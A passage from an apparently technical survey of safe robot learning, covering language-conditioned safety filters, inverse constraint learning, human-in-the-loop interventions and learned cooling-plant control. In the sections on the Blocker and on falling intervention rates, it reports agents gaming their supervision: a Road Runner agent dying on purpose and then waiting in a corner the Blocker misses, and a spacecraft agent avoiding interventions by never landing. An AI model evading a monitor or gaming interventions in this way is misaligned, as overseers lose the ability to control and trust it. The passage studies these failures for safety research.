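A sentence is easier to provide than a picture. Some robot policies already take instructions in words, but Tabbara, Yang and Sibai found that adding a safety rule to the instruction can have little effect on what the robot does (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, 2026). They trained a separate filter that receives the camera images and a rule such as "avoid the milk box". The filter uses the internal representation of π0.5, a large robot model that processes images and text together. Like LatentCBF, it looks for a safe action close to the proposed one.

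They tested it in simulation on three kinds of task. In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal while avoiding the named objects. In Safe Wipe, it wipes up dirt under the same kind of rule. In the third task, the arm must stack coloured blocks in a set order, although the task policy always reaches for the nearest block. For comparison, they trained a version of the filter that received the exact object positions and a code for the rule.

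| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with cameras and a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab: task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The filter worked well for choosing the right block but poorly for avoiding obstacles. In Safe Grab, it prevented fewer than half of the collisions, and the arm completed the task in only 40% of runs. The problem remained even when the filter used exact positions instead of camera images, so the cameras were only part of the cause. The task policy follows a fixed plan, and the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without finding a way round. The camera images also lacked depth information, so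 they did not show whether the arm was touching an object or only in front of it.

The filter responded to the wording. In a version of Safe Grab where the policy steered the arm straight at an object, the arm touched the object in 26% of runs if the sentence named it and in 74% if it did not. For objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so naming the object made little difference.

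Training this filter required a simulator that could measure the distance between the arm and every object. A spill can't be measured as a distance, so somebody has to label the failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as labellers on 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, wrongly reported a failure in about 5% of the safe images but recognised only 56.4% of the real failures. Another model recognised 85.6% of the failures but raised a false alarm for almost two thirds of the safe images. A failure classifier trained on the first model's labels would classify many failures as safe, and one trained on the second's would block much of what the robot is supposed to do.

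## Inferring unstated constraints from safe demonstrations

Some dangers are hard to label even for a person who avoids them every day. A good driver does not tailgate, but would struggle to say exactly when following another car becomes tailgating. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the unknown rules an expert follows, using only safe demonstrations and the reward the expert was trying to earn. If the expert passed up reward that was easy to get, a constraint probably ruled it out.

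### Two alternating steps

J(π) and C(π) are again a policy's expected reward and expected cost, but the cost function c is now unknown. The usual algorithm begins with a cost of zero everywhere and alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy π that maximises J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ δ, where δ is a small limit.
2. Adjust c to make C(π) − C(π_E) as large as possible, where π_E is the expert's policy.

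The second step amounts to training a classifier that gives a high cost to states only the learner visits and a low cost to states the expert visits. The algorithm stops when the learner behaves like the expert.

Suppose a robot crosses a tiled floor, moving straight or diagonally, and loses one point per step. Walls leave two routes to the goal. The short route crosses tiles A, B, C and D and takes five steps. The expert chooses the long route, which takes eight.

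In the first round there is no constraint, so the learner takes the short route and scores −5, compared with the expert's −8. The second step raises the cost of A, B, C and D, because only the learner visited them. In the next round the learner takes the long route, like the expert, and the algorithm stops.

The learned constraint explains the demonstration, but so would many others. One forbidden tile is enough to close the short route, so the expert could be avoiding any of the 15 possible combinations of A, B, C and D. The algorithm has forbidden all four. Different constraints can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from the demonstration which one the expert was following. This is called the identifiability problem. If the robot later has to fetch something from tile D, the learned constraint will stop it, even though D may be safe.

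Suppose that in a second demonstration the expert starts beside C and walks through C and D to the goal. Those two tiles must be safe, so A, B or both must be forbidden. In a third demonstration, the expert starts beside B. If the expert walks through B, the forbidden tile must be A. If the expert takes a longer route, B is forbidden and A could be either safe or forbidden.

Demonstrations of several tasks help for the same reason, since each new task can take the expert to different tiles. MT-ICL, a 2023 algorithm, learns one constraint for all the tasks by summing the difference in the second step over every task. The choice of tasks also matters, so *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses start and goal positions to make the next demonstration as informative as possible.

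Without such variety, the algorithm tends to forbid whatever the expert never visited. Yang and Sibai (2025) saw this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* with a simulated robot that had to get past a round obstacle. The demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, so the learned constraint correctly ruled out the obstacle but also ruled out the open space farther away.

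### Why the constraint depends on the machine

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that an ideal algorithm recovers the unsafe set, the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure set. Even unlimited demonstrations would not reveal the failure set, because a competent expert never enters an unsafe state. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the expert's rule forbids only the failures or also the states that lead to them.

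This is useful for building a safety filter, which needs the unsafe set anyway. But the unsafe set depends on how the demonstrator's machine moves. Suppose an expert drives the cart on the wet floor, where it needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. The learned constraint forbids driving at 1 m/s within 0.5 m of the wall. On a dry floor the cart can stop in 0.25 m, so the constraint would keep it twice as far from the wall as necessary at that speed.

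Transferring the constraint the other way, from strong braking to weak, need not make the agent overcautious. The learned constraint then forbids moving at 1 m/s within 0.25 m of the wall. An agent that learns to obey it on the wet floor has to start braking earlier, but no earlier than safety requires. A filter that applied full braking only at the old boundary would still act too late, as the braking rule did.

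The paper's experiment used two simulated cars that steered around a round obstacle, one of which could change speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. MT-ICL learned a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. Each constraint resembled the unsafe set computed on a grid, and the less agile car had the larger constraint. The constraints were less accurate where demonstrations were sparse, and adding tasks took a lot of computation because the algorithm trains a new policy for every task in every round.

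To make a constraint easier to reuse, the paper suggests learning one constraint from each of several machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. The result should be closer to the failure set, but this approach has not been tested.

### Judging single states instead of whole runs

Some methods score a whole run at once. ICRL, from 2021, rates how safe each step looks from 0 to 1 and multiplies the ratings. A run of 100 steps rated 0.99 each scores only 0.37. A single step rated 0.01 lowers the run's score to 0.01 or less, even if the agent returns to safety immediately, so the agent has little incentive to recover from a mistake.

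Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, address this with SafeQIL, which judges each state separately. It never writes down a constraint. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the agent's reward at each step becomes

φ · r + (1 − φ) · log φ

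where r is the ordinary task reward. With r = 1, a familiar state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89, while an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. An agent that has strayed can thus improve its reward at any time by returning to familiar states.

SafeQIL also limits the estimated future reward, Q, in unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds the closest demonstrated state and uses that state's value as a ceiling. Training lowers only the estimates above this ceiling. This is meant to stop the agent from pursuing a rewarding shortcut that no expert took. A further term trains Q directly on the demonstrations.

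An earlier method from the same researchers, presented in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025), stayed closer to plain imitation. It maximised reward while limiting how far the policy's choice of actions could differ from the expert's. SafeQIL leaves more room for improvement in familiar states, but it still treats unfamiliar states as if they were unsafe. On the tiled floor, SafeQIL would discourage all four tiles of the short route.

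Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. For each task, a person recorded 40 safe demonstrations with a keyboard. The comparison included SAC, which ignores safety, and three methods that learn from the demonstrations: ICRL, VICRL (which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints) and SAC-GAIL (which only imitates). Each cell shows the average reward, then the average cost per episode:

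| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 7.5 / 0 |

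SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, and its cost was lower than ICRL's on every task. But its cost stayed far above the person's, which was zero, and it matched the person's reward only in the circling task. In the last two tasks its reward was negative, so it was hardly doing the task. The results are averages of only three training runs, and in the button task the spread of SafeQIL's cost (73) was larger than the average cost.

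Papadopoulos and Vouros measure the balance between caution and reward by dividing the percentage drop in cost by the percentage drop in reward, both relative to SAC. SafeQIL scored 0.38, 1.71, 0.64 and 0.54 on the four tasks. It came first on the first task, narrowly behind VICRL on the second, and behind SAC-GAIL on the other two. When the researchers penalized variation between runs, SafeQIL also came first on the button task.

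This ratio can overrate a cautious agent, as can the one Thananjeyan and colleagues used for Recovery RL. An agent that earned no reward and caused no cost would score 1, which is better than SafeQIL's score on three of the four tasks. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings to improve the ratio, which requires knowing the true cost. An engineer trying to discover the constraint would not know that cost.

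They then removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on the first task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Without the training on demonstrations, the cost fell to 8, but the reward dropped to −3.7. Removing the ceiling on Q lowered the average cost to 29 but made the results vary much more between runs.

More demonstrations generally made the methods worse. With 320 demonstrations of the first task instead of 40, SafeQIL's cost plus its spread between runs slightly exceeded SAC's. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect, but did not test, that the person's habits changed over several days of recording, so the demonstrations included different actions in nearly identical situations. In the tiled-floor example, every new demonstration helps only because the expert is consistent.

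### Learning from routes the expert turned down

In the first of the two alternating steps, the learner tries out behaviour that may be forbidden, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine. Some methods use a fixed dataset instead, but the dataset must include examples of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes this requirement with CF-KKT, a method that uses imagined forbidden behaviour in place of recorded examples.

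The software first trains a dynamics model on the safe demonstrations. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the expert's actions and predicts the next 24 steps. If the predicted reward, including an estimate of later reward, is higher than the expert's, the software treats the predicted route as forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct if the expert is perfect and the predictions are exact. If the route that earns more were allowed, a perfect expert would have taken it. On the tiled floor, the five-step route would count as forbidden because it earns more than the eight-step one. As before, the argument doesn't identify which tile on the route breaks the constraint.

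The second source of information is the demonstration itself. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what must hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. In the simplest case, without any dynamics, they require

slope of the reward = λ · slope of c, with λ ≥ 0 and λ · c = 0

where c ≤ 0 is the constraint. Suppose a robot's reward equals its speed v, but the expert always drives at 0.5 m/s. If the constraint has the form v − limit ≤ 0, both slopes are 1, so λ must be 1. Then c must be zero at the expert's speed, which puts the limit at 0.5 m/s. An expert who could safely have gone faster would have done so.

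CF-KKT trains a neural network to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions on the demonstrations and to give the imagined routes a positive cost. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from unsafe examples, on five simulated robots with hidden limits. The last two columns give the number of steps in a 1,000-step episode that broke the limit, averaged over ten training runs:

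| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed up to 0.5 m/s | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined speed of four joints up to 1 rad/s | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle up to 0.3 radians | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Position no further back than −3 m | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed up to 1 m/s | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every robot and also earned more reward on the second and third, though its results varied widely on the last three. The claim that it needs no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 further steps from a dataset that may contain violations, after removing the steps that the learned constraint rejected.

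The learned constraints also differed in how permissive they were. For the first ant, the true limit allows 77% of the steps in that dataset. A constraint trained only on imagined routes allowed none of them, one trained only on the KKT conditions allowed 99%, and one trained on both allowed 68%. Training on both produced constraints stricter than the true limit for all five robots, by an average of 12 percentage points.

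Zhang and colleagues compared the learned maps of forbidden areas with the real ones in four simulated mazes. They scored each map by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area that either covered, so a perfect map would score 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. A robot that planned its route with CF-KKT's map spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's. Some of this time was due to steering, since the robot cut corners and spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden areas even with the correct map.

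### Turning demonstrations into a safety filter

A learned constraint can also supply the labels for training a safety filter. Yang and Sibai use these labels to train a control barrier function, B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Like LatentCBF, the filter limits how fast an action may reduce the safety margin, and it corrects the action only as much as needed to meet that limit.

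The method replaces the reward with a reference controller that performs the task but does not account for danger. In each round, the software runs this controller with a filter based on the current constraint, then raises the cost of states that the filtered controller visits and the expert does not. After the last round, the software uses the learned constraint to label states from unfiltered runs as safe or unsafe, and trains B on those labels.

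Yang and Sibai tested the filter on four simulated systems. They compared it with a filter trained on the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each cell shows the collision rate, then the share of runs that succeeded:

| System | Learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% | 0% / 10% |
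| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5% / 95% |
| Car | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69% / 6% |
| Quadrotor | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% | 75% / 0% |

On the first three systems, the learned constraint was almost as good as the true labels. On the quadrotor, which has six state variables, it led to about eleven times as many collisions as the true labels did. Part of the difference came from a shortcut that replaced the barrier function with a coarse search over actions until the last round. Without the shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9%, but training took about a quarter longer.

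The filter needs more prior knowledge than SafeQIL or CF-KKT, because engineers must supply the equations of motion as well as the reference controller. They must also choose the cost above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values between 0.3 and 0.6 and found that a poor choice can make the filter much worse. They suggest trying several values on validation data. If engineers compare those values by counting collisions, they must first define what counts as a collision.

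### When the expert has other reasons

All these methods treat the expert's detours as safety measures, but a person might take the eight-step route out of habit, or because the floor is smoother there. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if an expert departs from the reference controller for any reason other than safety, the learned constraint becomes too strict. Their experiments did not test this with people, since the demonstrations came from software that departed only to avoid danger.

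Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of what happens when the expert is less than optimal. In a simpler version of their method, engineers specify the form of the constraint and the software finds only one number. From a single demonstration by the HalfCheetah robot, it estimated the limit on the robot's position as −2.98 m, close to the true value of −3 m. For an ant robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05 m, which would needlessly rule out almost a metre of safe ground. The ant's demonstration fitted the KKT conditions less well, so it was probably further from optimal.

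The software also needs the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it, violations per episode rose from 15 to 89 for the second ant and from 54 to 134 for HalfCheetah, more than with ICSDICE in both cases. The KKT conditions depend on the reward's slope, which can be wrong even where the predicted reward is nearly right.

Training the network to match the true slopes as well reduced the figures to 67 and 51. This shows that a learned reward would have to get the slopes right, but it does not solve the problem, because nobody could supply the true slopes of an unknown reward.

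### Tests on real robots

SafeQIL, CF-KKT and Yang and Sibai's filter have been tested only in simulation. The evidence from real hardware comes from *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which does not use reinforcement learning. Its software infers a constraint from depth-camera recordings, and a conventional planner then finds a route that obeys it.

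The software reduces each recording to the centre of each object and a few tracked points on the objects. It then uses the KKT conditions to find limits on the distance between a point and an object, or on the angle of a line between two points. For example, it can learn how far a robot carrying a cup must stay from an obstacle and how far the cup may tilt. People can easily check these limits, but the software can learn only the kinds of rule that engineers have provided for.

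Qiu and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot and KUKA arms on five tasks:

| Task on real hardware | Trials | Error in the learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Drive around an obstacle | 5 | 2.1 cm |
| Carry a cup past an obstacle | 5 | 4.5 cm |
| Pull a rope around an obstacle | 6 | 2.9 cm |
| Pick up a cup, pour and put it down | 5 | 2.0 cm |
| Place a hammer on a shelf | 5 | 0.4 cm |

The robots reached the goal safely in all 26 trials. For the last two tasks, the software learned from videos of a person, so nobody had to operate a robot to record the demonstrations. It also detected when each stage of the task ended, so it could learn different limits for carrying the cup and pouring from it.

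With so few trials per task, a substantial failure rate could go unnoticed. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. In simulation, the rope avoided the obstacle in 92 of 100 trials of the rope task. A robot with that success rate would have a 61% chance of completing six trials without a failure.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the software must be given the expert's exact goal. In the simulated driving task, they gave it three possible goals and had it estimate how much each one mattered to the expert. It correctly identified the main goal, and the error in the learned distance rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 cm. But the true goal was one of the three options. If an expert cared about something not on the list, the software could misclassify that preference as a constraint.

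## A person who stops the agent, and a model that learns to do the same

A demonstration shows what a person chose to do, but the learner has to guess what the person was avoiding. A person who watches the agent learn can show this more directly by stopping a dangerous action just before it happens. This method doesn't need rules written in advance, but the person has to keep watching.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

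Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could bring an agent through training without a single catastrophe, and whether software could then take over the job. Their method has three stages:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The software records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
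2. The software trains a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocks some safe actions.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Dying in an Atari game does no harm, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as a catastrophe. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 of these events in every game.

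| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the person and the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not trained with, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

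For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but were never blocked. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, apparently because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. An agent that had mastered Pong with the Blocker in place still proposed about one catastrophic action every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

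### A danger the Blocker did not recognise

In the game Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that runs from a coyote. Agents often learn to die at the right moment so they can repeat the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. This position looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

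Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a few labeling errors had caused most of the deaths. Some deaths still occurred. An agent that earns reward from a forbidden outcome keeps trying new actions until it finds one that the Blocker misses.

### How long a person has to watch

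The researchers estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations a person must watch to see one such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

This took little time because the untrained agent kept attempting the catastrophe. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A supervisor has to watch a safer agent for longer because the Blocker still needs examples of danger.

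Some dangers also appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all those frames would take at least a year. Even Space Invaders would have needed about 70 hours of watching without a workaround. After being penalized for shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed beside it, so the person saw too few attempts to shoot the others. The researchers solved this by starting some episodes in other positions.

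### Correcting a real robot while it learns

Robots that learn from far less data make human supervision more practical. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which robot arms learn from camera images while a person stands by with a 3D mouse. The person can take control at any step, move the arm for a while and then hand control back.

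Before training, people record examples of success and failure, and a classifier learns to recognise a completed task. The classifier supplies the only positive reward. People also record 20 to 30 demonstrations.

The software keeps a demonstration store, which starts with these recordings, and a second store, which collects data during training. A person's corrections go into both, but the policy's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its data from each store. If the demonstration store holds 4,000 steps and the other holds 40,000, training uses each corrective step 11 times as often as one of the policy's own. The algorithm can learn from actions the policy didn't choose, so it avoids the bias that takeovers cause in the basic update for walking robots.

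The table shows five of the tasks, with 100 test trials for each. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies to imitate people. These policies learned from about as many corrections as HIL-SERL did in the first four tasks, and from 50 demonstrations in the last.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
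| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |

The corrections made a large difference on some tasks. When the researchers replaced them with more demonstrations, 200 in total, success fell to 48% for the memory card and zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

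Luo and colleagues tracked the intervention rate as a running average over 20 episodes. In the tasks they plotted, it fell to zero by the end of training. The person's takeovers also became shorter, because the policy needed only small corrections.

Besides the person, an engineered low-level controller provided protection. It made the arm safe enough to try random actions when it touched objects, much as the gait controller steadied Google's walking robots. The main results measure success, speed and interventions, but not collisions or damage.

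### Two ways to learn from one takeover

When a person takes over from the agent, their movement is an example of what to do, and their decision to step in is evidence that something was already going wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on the decision to step in alone. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

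Suppose a robot arm is inserting a memory card, and a person takes over after the third step:

| Step | In control | Label as an example | Reward as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move towards the slot | Policy | None | 0 |
| 2. Tilt the card | Policy | None | 0 |
| 3. Push the tilted card down | Policy | None | −1 |
| 4. Lift the card | Person | Copy this | 0 |
| 5. Straighten it | Person | Copy this | 0 |
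| 6. Push it in | Policy | None | 0 |

Pure imitation uses only steps 4 and 5, so the policy learns to rescue a tilted card but not to avoid tilting it. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the action just before the takeover and zero to all others. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no later takeovers, step 3 has a value of −1, step 2 −0.9 and step 1 −0.81. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier steps in a safety critic, but here the person can step in before anything breaks.

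HIL-SERL stores the person's movements as good examples but learns from the task reward, so it does not directly penalise step 3. The push can even look good, because the rescue after it led to success. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly making long corrections that finish the task, because this makes the policy's estimates of future reward too high.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem. It gives the person's actions a small bonus to encourage the policy to explore near them. If the person acts at steps 4 and 5 and each action earns a bonus of 0.1, an ordinary value estimate could pass 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.171 back to step 3 and reward the mistake that caused the takeover. Q-OIL therefore trains two estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other omits it and supplies all predictions of later reward, so the bonus rewards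 only the corrections.

*OHP-RL* (2026) treats a human takeover as an expression of preference that directly shapes the policy's updates, rather than as a demonstration or more stored data.

### People step in when the robot is stuck

Using takeovers as evidence of danger assumes that people take over because of danger. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when people intervene by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. They used a separately trained policy to estimate how good each situation and action was. The robot's latest action was hardly any worse just before a takeover than at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while or had lost some of its progress.

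Their corrections were also worse than their own demonstrations. In the same situations, the fully trained policy chose different actions with higher estimated value, partly because a task can have several good solutions. For example, a person might steer the gripper to the left of an object when the policy has learned to grasp it from the right.

Corrections may be even worse on complicated robots. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, and cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot's hand jump.

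When four people supervised simulated robots, the learning methods from HIL-SERL and RLIF failed within the allotted number of steps, while Q-OIL reached a high success rate with fewer interventions. On a real arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than that of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL makes corrections more useful for learning a task, but takeovers prompted by slow progress are poor training data for a safety filter.

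### Handing the corrections to software

Stalled robots are also expensive. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, attribute most of the human effort in such training to attempts that are not unsafe but are going nowhere. Their software takes over from the policy when progress stops. It estimates how close the task is to completion, V, from 0 to 1, and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

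R = (1 − V) · Σ γⁱ (ε − change in V, i steps ago)

Suppose V has stayed at 0.4 for five steps and ε is 0.02. Ignoring the discount γ, R is 0.6 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.06. If V had risen by 0.02 at each step, R would be zero. When R is high enough, the software finds a similar situation in its record of earlier interventions and steers the arm towards a state from which the recorded attempt made progress.

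On five real tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded in 81% of test runs, and people controlled 34.3% of the training steps. With UniIntervene, success rose to 88% and people controlled 14.6% of the steps. But the trigger responds to stalled progress, so it may miss an arm that is approaching its goal quickly and is about to hit someone.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced human involvement much further. Its software learns to choose whether the arm is controlled by the policy, by a controller that steers it back towards a demonstrated path, or by a program that builds a plan from ready-made movements. The software regularly lets the policy act alone to measure what the policy can do.

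| Average over five real tasks | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|
| Success after training | 83.67% | 89.67% |
| Steps under human control | 54.03% | 0.77% |
| Steps under human or automatic control | 54.03% | 56.04% |

The policy had no more freedom overall, because software made nearly all the corrections people had made before. Without the hand-built program, the policy learned nothing on the two tasks the researchers tested, so engineers had reduced the need for human attention by putting more of their own knowledge into the software.

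The human share also understates the time a person spends supervising. In the longest task, people controlled the arm for 0.3% of a 131-minute run, or about 24 seconds. They still had to be ready to stop it, because Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as the final safeguard, and the policy sometimes entered unsafe states early in training.

### Dangers that come too fast or too early

Saunders and colleagues could slow down their games, but a physical robot's surroundings can't be slowed down. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge an observation. If a person took that long to judge the cart from the first section, the cart would travel 1.6 m at top speed before it began to brake. It needs another metre to stop, so the person would have to notice the danger while the cart was still 2.6 m from the wall. Luo and colleagues' Jenga task was too fast for useful corrections, so they gave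 the robot 30 demonstrations instead.

A late reaction also produces a misleading label. If the arm has already started on its own to lift the tilted card when the person takes over, RLIF penalises the lift most heavily, although it was the right move. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) found that delaying a simulated supervisor's interventions made RLIF perform worse.

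All the catastrophes in the Atari tests could be avoided at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game. Other dangers begin long before anyone can see them. In Pong, for example, the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. Some dangers may never be visible. A person watching the pan of wax that Kim and colleagues used would have found its temperature as hard to judge as it was to measure with an ordinary camera.

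### What a falling intervention rate shows

In HIL-SERL, the intervention rate fell and the policy then succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials, which is good evidence that the rate fell because the policy had learned the task. But the supervisors also chose to step in less as the policy improved, so the rate partly reflects their own decisions. It would also fall if a supervisor became tired or too trusting.

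An agent can avoid intervention without doing anything useful. Pronovost and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft under a supervisor that stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the agent learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The researchers solved this by also penalising the agent for departing from an earlier policy that contained some information about how to land. The added penalty brought no meaningful improvement when the earlier policy had learned only to avoid interventions.

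An agent can also be dangerous even when the Blocker rarely intervenes. In Pong, attempted catastrophes became about 600 times rarer during training, yet the agent would still have caused some without the Blocker. In Road Runner, the Blocker did not intervene when the agent waited in the corner, because the Blocker did not classify this as dangerous. Its intervention rate could therefore have stayed low while deaths increased.

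Testing the policy without help is more informative, but it can still miss rare failures. A policy that succeeds a hundred times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Luo and colleagues also did not test HIL-SERL in unstructured surroundings, where people and objects move unpredictably.

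## Cooling systems run by a learning controller

Most of the systems so far ran in laboratories or simulators, where researchers decided what counted as dangerous. Cooling plants are among the few places where companies have let a learning controller run equipment that customers depend on, within limits set by the plants' operators.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended settings for data centre cooling, and Google (2016) reported that machine learning had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. Operators had to check each recommendation and carry it out by hand, which they found too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the software's successor, which controls the cooling in several data centres directly.

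Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account of such a controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems, to adapt Google's method to two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their controller, BCOOLER, ran the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the buildings.

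### One control cycle

BCOOLER does not move valves or fans itself. It chooses 12 settings, such as the target water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run, and ordinary equipment controllers carry them out. Every five minutes, the system goes through these steps:

1. The software reads 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow and which machines are on.
2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, leaving out any that break a constraint on the settings themselves.
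3. Ten neural networks predict the results of each combination over the next 15 minutes. They estimate the average power use and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained sensor readings will reach.
4. The software discards every combination that it expects to push a reading past its limit.
5. It picks one of the remaining combinations, usually the one with the lowest predicted power use.
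6. The building management system, which normally runs the plant, applies its own safety checks. It can change the settings before it passes them to the equipment.
7. If no combination survives, or a reading passes its limit by more than a tolerated amount, the building's ordinary rule-based controller takes over.

Step 2 is exact, because the software can check a setting before sending it. Step 4 is only as accurate as the predictions, and it covers only the next 15 minutes. A plant could stay within its limits for that long even though it is already in the unsafe set.

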